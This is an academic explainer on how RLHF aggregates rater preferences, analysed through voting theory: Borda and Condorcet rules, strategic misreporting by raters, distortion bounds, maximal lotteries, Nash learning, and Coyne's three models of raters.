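When training follows the Borda order, six of the ten raters see their favourite response, a, lose to b. Whether they have grounds for complaint depends on the standard used to judge the rule. Voting theorists ask how a rule treats majorities and honest voters, while economists more often ask how much people benefit on average. Both standards assume that raters are entitled to a say, but developers don't always hire them for that purpose.

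### Majorities and compromises

Under a Borda count, a response can lose even when far more than six in ten raters rank it first. Suppose a fraction f of raters rank x first and y second, and everyone else ranks y first and x last. With m responses, x averages f(m − 1) points per rater and y averages f(m − 2) + (1 − f)(m − 1), so y wins whenever f is less than (m − 1)/m. With three responses, y can win even when just under two thirds of raters rank x first. With nine, the most that OpenAI showed its InstructGPT raters, y can win even when almost 89 percent rank x first.

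Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a defect. They argue that the language model should give the answer a majority ranks first, if there is one, and should give the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

A defender of the Borda count could reply that b is the better compromise. All ten raters rank b first or second, whereas four rank a last. Replacing a with b moves six raters from their first choice to their second, a loss of six places. It moves three others from third to first and the last rater from third to second, a gain of seven places. The Borda winner is always the response with the best average position, which here is 1.7 for b, 1.8 for a and 2.5 for c.

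There are also limits to how far a Borda count can depart from majority opinion. The average scaled Borda count over all responses is always one half. A Condorcet winner wins more than half the votes against every other response, so it scores above average and can never come last. For the same reason, a response that loses to every other by majority can never win.

Counting only first choices gives no such protection. If four raters rank x > y > z, three rank y > z > x and three rank z > y > x, then x has the most first choices, although six of the ten raters prefer both y and z to x. The Borda count puts y first with 13 points, ahead of z with 9 and x with 8.

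### How a third response can reverse two others

If the developer had left out c, the ten raters would have chosen a over b by six votes to four. Including c puts b ahead, although nobody has changed their mind about a and b. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two.

An added response can change which response ranks first without being any rater's favourite. Shirali and colleagues show this with the two equally common types of rater from the earlier temperature example. The first type values x at 6 and y at 1, and the second values x at 3 and y at 9. At a temperature of 1, y narrowly has the higher Borda count when x and y are the only responses. Adding a response that both types value at 2 puts x ahead, with a scaled count of 0.62 to y's 0.55. The new response helps x because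 both types prefer x to it, while the first type prefers it to y.

The Borda count is one of many voting rules that violate independence. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that with three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy independence, respect unanimous preferences and avoid making one person a dictator.

The economist Eric Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is too strict, because it prevents a rule from taking any account of how strongly people prefer one option to another. Maskin's weaker version lets the group's ranking of two options also depend on how many other options each person places between them. The Borda count satisfies this version. A rater who places a above b with j responses in between gives a exactly j + 1 more points than b, so these gaps determine a's lead:

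| Raters | Ranking | Responses between a and b | Effect on a's lead over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | a > b > c | 0 | +6 |
| 3 | b > c > a | 1 | −6 |
| 1 | c > b > a | 0 | −1 |

The total is −1, so b wins by one point. If the three raters in the middle row had ranked b > a > c instead, they would have reduced a's lead by only 3 points, and a would have won by 2. Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies the weaker condition and several standard ones, such as treating all voters alike.

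Pairwise labels contain this information even though no rater reports a whole ranking. The share of raters who prefer b to c, minus the share who prefer a to c, equals the share who rank b > c > a minus the share who rank a > c > b. For the ten raters, this is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which matches the three raters in the middle row.

The number of responses a rater ranks between two others is a poor measure of how strongly the rater prefers one to the other, because it depends on which responses the developer happened to collect. Six of the ten raters rank a just above b, and three rank b above a with c in between. Adding near-copies of c would widen the gap for those three. Yet in the utilities that Siththaranjan and colleagues assign, the three have a smaller difference between a and b than the six do. The three value b at 3 and a at 0, while the six value a at 10 and b at 3.

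### How a rater can gain by misreporting

Raters who know how the developer combines their labels can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. The six who rank a > b > c want a to win, and its only serious rival is b. They already choose a over b whenever the two are compared, but they can also lower b's Borda count by claiming to prefer c to b.

| What the raters report | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
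|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 12 | 13 | 5 | b |
| One of the six reports a > c > b | 12 | 12 | 6 | a and b tie |
| Two of the six do | 12 | 11 | 7 | a |
| All six do | 12 | 7 | 11 | a |
| All six do, and two who rank b first report c > b > a | 12 | 5 | 13 | c |

Two dishonest raters are enough to put a ahead of b. They lower b's share against c from 90 to 70 percent, and the fully trained rewards become 0.69 for a, 0.55 for b and 0 for c. One dishonest rater produces a tie, which still helps a by giving it some chance of being chosen.

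The last two rows show that this tactic can leave the six with the response they like least. If all six try it, c comes within a point of winning. Two of the raters who rank b first can then make c win by lying as well, and they have a reason to, because they prefer c to a.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this incentive makes RLHF vulnerable, citing Michael Dummett's work on the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds that contributors could also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to provide. Neither work reports raters doing this. A rater would need to care about the trained model's answers and know which responses were close rivals. An employee paid to label strangers' prompts may not care about the outcome, but an organised group contributing to a public dataset might.

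Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, every voting rule without chance or a dictator sometimes gives a voter a reason to lie. But rules differ in how often this happens. Under the Copeland rule, none of the ten raters could gain by lying. The six already get their favourite, and the other four can't stop a from winning both its contests by six votes to four.

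### When does Borda order follow average benefit?

An economist might instead rank responses by average utility, meaning how much good they do people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count gives the same order if raters' deviations from the average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response.

The proof compares how two responses, x and y, fare against each opponent. If x has a higher average utility than y, then x is at least as likely as y to beat any third response, because the deviations behave the same way for both. The proof also requires that even a small lead in average utility changes some choices, so x beats y more than half the time. Adding up the comparisons gives x the higher Borda count.

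Independence is a strong assumption. A rater who likes long answers will tend to like all of them, so this rater's deviations for two long answers will rise together. The theorem also requires raters to disagree equally about every response, which rules out a set that mixes bland answers with divisive ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a company that trains an assistant to help high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant mentions it less often. Most users benefit slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college.

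Suppose that 80 percent of customers lose 1 unit of utility when the assistant mentions the grant, and the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2, yet only 20 percent of labels favour it. Majority rule would also leave the grant out, so this failure isn't specific to the Borda count. A reward model could avoid it if the prompt revealed the student's income, because it could then score the same answer differently for different students.

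The example with ten raters shows a failure caused by the Borda count itself. With the utilities Siththaranjan and colleagues assign to the raters, the majority on every pair prefers the response with the higher average utility, but the Borda count still ranks b above a.

Ranking responses by average utility would have drawbacks too. In a Borda count, no rater can put one response more than m − 1 points ahead of another, which limits each rater's influence. Average utility has no such limit unless the utility scale is bounded, so a few people with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving strong preferences more weight would help in the Pell Grant case, but that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

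### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Even a developer who wants to maximise average utility can't always do so with anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two responses, x and y, and two equally common types of rater. Response x is worth 0 to everyone. Response y has different values in two cases:

| | Value of y to the first type | Value of y to the second type | Average value of y |
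|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

In both cases the first type prefers y and the second type prefers x, so the labels split evenly. A deterministic algorithm that receives the same labels must give the same rewards in both cases. It is therefore wrong in case 2 if it ranks y above x, and wrong in case 1 if it ranks x above y or ties them.

Noisy answers don't remove the difficulty, even though they sometimes show how strongly raters feel. Shirali and colleagues prove that when choice probabilities vary continuously with utility, no algorithm given only anonymous labels can guarantee a better-than-chance probability of ranking responses by average utility.

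Knowing who gave each label can help. Suppose that one rater of each type labels every pair, and that each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula. The odds that all of them choose x rather than all choosing y are the product of the types' separate odds, which is

e^(sum over types of [u(x) − u(y)]).

The unanimous labels therefore determine the sum of the types' utility differences, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. Shirali and colleagues use this to design a loss that discards every pair on which the types disagree. They also prove that, with more than three types, any loss of this general form that finds the best policy must discard those pairs.

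They tested the idea by training reward models built on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. To collect unanimous labels, they sampled the three types' answers to each pair repeatedly until all three agreed. Training on these labels agreed with the types' average utility on 93.9 percent of test pairs, compared with 89.6 percent for ordinary training on anonymous labels. Collecting unanimous labels this way depends on raters sometimes changing their answers. If the ten raters never do, they will never agree about a and b, however often the developer asks.

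### When everyone's second choice wins

Shirali and colleagues also argue that Borda-style training promotes mediocrity. In their example, three equally common types of rater judge summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda count, although it has the lowest average utility and no type of rater strongly favours it. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula, it wins 50.3 percent of comparisons against each of the others. If raters always choose the summary they value more, it wins two thirds of those comparisons.

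The medium summary is also the Condorcet winner, so it would win under majority rule too. Choosing it is not obviously a mistake, because it is worth something to every type, while a short or long summary delights one type and is worth nothing to the other two. Someone who cared most about the worst-off type would also choose it.

Shirali and colleagues reject that last standard because the labels can't show which type is worst off. A rater's choices depend only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to all of someone's utilities leaves every label unchanged. If we add 10 for the second and third types, the first type is always the worst off, and the long summary becomes the best choice under that standard. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' utilities gives a ranking that such additions never change. They recommend weighting everyone equally, but acknowledge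 that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

A similar preference for the middle appeared in a small training experiment with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. One of three equally common types of rater liked responses near a central position best, and the other two preferred positions ten steps to either side. Average utility was highest near the two outer positions, but direct preference optimization favoured the centre.

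### How much average utility can Borda lose?

These examples show that the Borda winner can have a lower average utility than another response, but not how much lower it can be. Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case with distortion, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method delivers. A distortion of 3 means that a method can deliver as little as a third of the best achievable average.

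If raters always choose the response they value more, the distortion of the Borda count has no upper limit. For example, suppose the six of the ten raters who like a still value it at 10, but everyone's values for b and c are divided by 100. The rankings stay the same, so b still wins, but a's average utility is now 214 times b's.

Noise in raters' choices rules out such extreme cases. As in the earlier example with a minority of 6 percent, suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater prefers x to y with probability σ(k(u(x) − u(y))), where k measures how sharply raters' choices depend on differences in utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, which is used above for the strength of the KL penalty.) At k = 4.6, a rater picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 99 percent of the time. A response worth only slightly more than another wins only slightly more than half the time,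 so b could no longer win 90 percent of its comparisons with c because of a tiny difference in utility.

Their proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Averaging a curve over different raters loses information about their average utility, but averaging a straight line doesn't. Let s = k/4, the slope of the choice probability when two responses are equally good. Let t = σ(k) − 1/2, which is the average slope between a utility difference of 0 and a difference of 1. The curve flattens as the difference grows, so t is smaller than s. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. Then for any two responses,

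t U(x) − s U(y) ≤ p(x,y) − 1/2 ≤ s U(x) − t U(y).

If a majority prefers x to y, the middle term is positive, so U(y) can be at most s/t times U(x). A Condorcet winner beats the response with the highest average utility, so its distortion is at most

s/t = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

The Borda winner, w, may lose to the best response, so the proof needs another step. Let V be the average utility of the opponents, weighted by how often they are sampled. The Borda count of w is at least one half, because the average count is one half. Applying the upper line to all its comparisons gives V ≤ (s/t) U(w). The Borda count of w is also at least that of the best response, x*, so

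s U(w) − t V ≥ t U(x*) − s V.

Combining the two inequalities gives U(x*) ≤ (s/t)² U(w), so the Borda count can reduce utility by a factor of at most (s/t)². For large k, this bound grows like k²/4.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, give a bound of 2s/t when all opponents have equal weight. This is tighter than the older bound only when k exceeds about 3.8.

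| Sharpness k | s/t | Borda bound, Gölz and colleagues | Borda bound, Alipour and Goyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

Gölz and colleagues also construct cases in which the Borda count's distortion is close to k when k is large. Together with the newer bound, these cases put the Borda count's worst-case distortion at about k, or twice s/t.

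With one label per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than s/t when there are many responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a case in which the labels split evenly on every pair. At k = 4.6, for instance, 18.7 percent of raters might value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority's strong preference then balances the majority's weak one in every comparison. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for any other response, but the labels don't distinguish it from the others, so a developer can only guess, and with many responses the guess will usually be wrong.

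Alipour and Goyal find that the Copeland rule has the same upper bound as the Borda count, and that its worst case is also about k. Worst-case average utility therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer one rule over the other.

A random ballot's distortion grows in proportion to the number of responses, which counts against using one. Suppose there are nine equal groups of raters with firm preferences. Each group has a different favourite response, worth 1 to that group and 0 to the others. A tenth response is worth 0.9 to everyone. A random ballot never chooses the tenth response and gives an average utility of 0.11. The Borda count chooses it, because it beats each of the others by eight votes to one.

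### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The maximal lottery achieves the best possible guarantee, s/t. It gives each response a probability, chosen so that no competing response would win more than half its comparisons against a response drawn from the lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used it as the alternative to RLHF in their colour experiment.

We can find these probabilities by imagining a game in which two players each pick a response. Each player's payoff is the share of raters who prefer that player's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in this game, so a player who uses it can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. For the ten raters, the lottery always picks response a, since a beats both other responses.

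If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses among the responses at random. Suppose 55 percent prefer x to y, 60 percent prefer y to z and 65 percent prefer z to x. The lottery gives x a probability of one third, y one half and z one sixth. An opponent who always picked x would win by 10 points against y half the time and lose by 30 points to z one sixth of the time, which averages to zero. An opponent who always picked y or z would also break even.

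The upper straight line gives the bound on distortion. The best response wins at most half its comparisons against the lottery, so its average utility is at most s/t times the lottery's.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model to approximate this equilibrium. It uses a model that predicts which of two responses raters would prefer, instead of a reward model that scores each response separately. Both players in the game are language models that must stay close to the reference policy.

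Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF keeps the s/t guarantee for any reference policy, any limit on KL divergence and any way of sampling pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of being compared. RLHF loses its own guarantee once the KL limit applies. In the earlier example with a minority of 6 percent, RLHF chose b over a because of how each compared with c, which the language model could hardly ever produce. NLHF would compare a with b directly and choose a, which 69 percent of raters prefer.

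Maximal lotteries also have drawbacks. If 51 percent of raters prefer one of two responses, the lottery always chooses it, so it would leave out the Pell Grant just as RLHF does. Results can also be good on average but poor for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) simulated noisy comparisons from ratings of coffee and of written completions, and measured distortion for the group that fared worst. At k = 4, NLHF's distortion for that group averaged 1.27 on the coffee ratings and 1.32 on the completions. A method that took the groups into account lowered these figures to 1.09 and 1.06, but a developer can use it only if they know each rater's group.

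### Witnesses or voters?

All these criticisms depend on raters having interests at stake. Suppose instead that the ten raters are judging which of three answers gives the correct dose of a medicine. Their judgments are then evidence about which answer is correct, and the Borda count is only a way of estimating that. No rater has a right to see their answer win, so if a is wrong, the six who chose it have no complaint when it loses.

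Some apparent faults of the Borda count look less serious if labels are treated as evidence rather than votes. When players are ranked by skill, two players' results against a third are good evidence of which is stronger, so the third player is not irrelevant. A rater who claims to prefer c to b in order to help a is giving false evidence rather than voting tactically. If the raters' errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the Borda count also agrees with majority rule once there are enough labels.

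Even so, the Borda count is not always the best estimator. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2005 that any rule that awards points by position is the maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of voters' errors, as Gölz and colleagues recount. Using the Borda count as an estimator therefore means assuming that raters make particular kinds of mistakes.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for raters, a finer division than witness or voter. In the first role, raters extend the developer's own judgment, and Coyne gives InstructGPT as an example. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. A developer in this position who thinks a is better than b can overrule the raters, whichever of the two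 the Borda count or the majority favours.

In the second role, raters provide evidence. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work here because the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them by how often they agreed. The right way to combine labels then depends on what they are evidence of. If they are evidence about a matter of fact, Coyne considers a majority vote on each pair defensible, by the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem. If they are evidence of what a community finds offensive, the developer needs to know what percentage of people hold each view. The fully trained reward model is a poor source for those percentages, since it predicts that 46 percent of the ten raters prefer a to b when 60 percent do.

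Raters resemble voters only in the third role, authority. In that role, their preferences count because of whom they represent, whether or not they are correct. Coyne argues that this requires a representative group of raters, acting as a "mini-legislature", and a developer who agrees to be bound by their decisions. Coyne treats majority rule as the default for such a body, partly because people who lose one vote can hope to win others, but notes that some philosophers doubt this. A minority that loses on every prompt would have no reason for that hope.

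Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions instead of training on one pool of labels. The developer might decide the assistant's tone, experts might check medical facts, and a representative group might decide whether the assistant should take sides on a political controversy. The developer would still have to decide how to weight the sets of labels when they conflict, and Coyne points out that this raises the same question about whose judgment should count.

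If raters do have authority, the Borda count lets the developer influence the result by choosing the responses and how often raters compare them. Majority rule avoids this problem when there is a Condorcet winner. In the example with ten raters, the developer can make b win by making c more than a quarter of the sampled responses, or make a win by making c rarer. The developer could decide the result this way even if every rater answered honestly and every label counted. Coyne warns that a company may appear to share responsibility for a model's behaviour with its raters while keeping most of the control.
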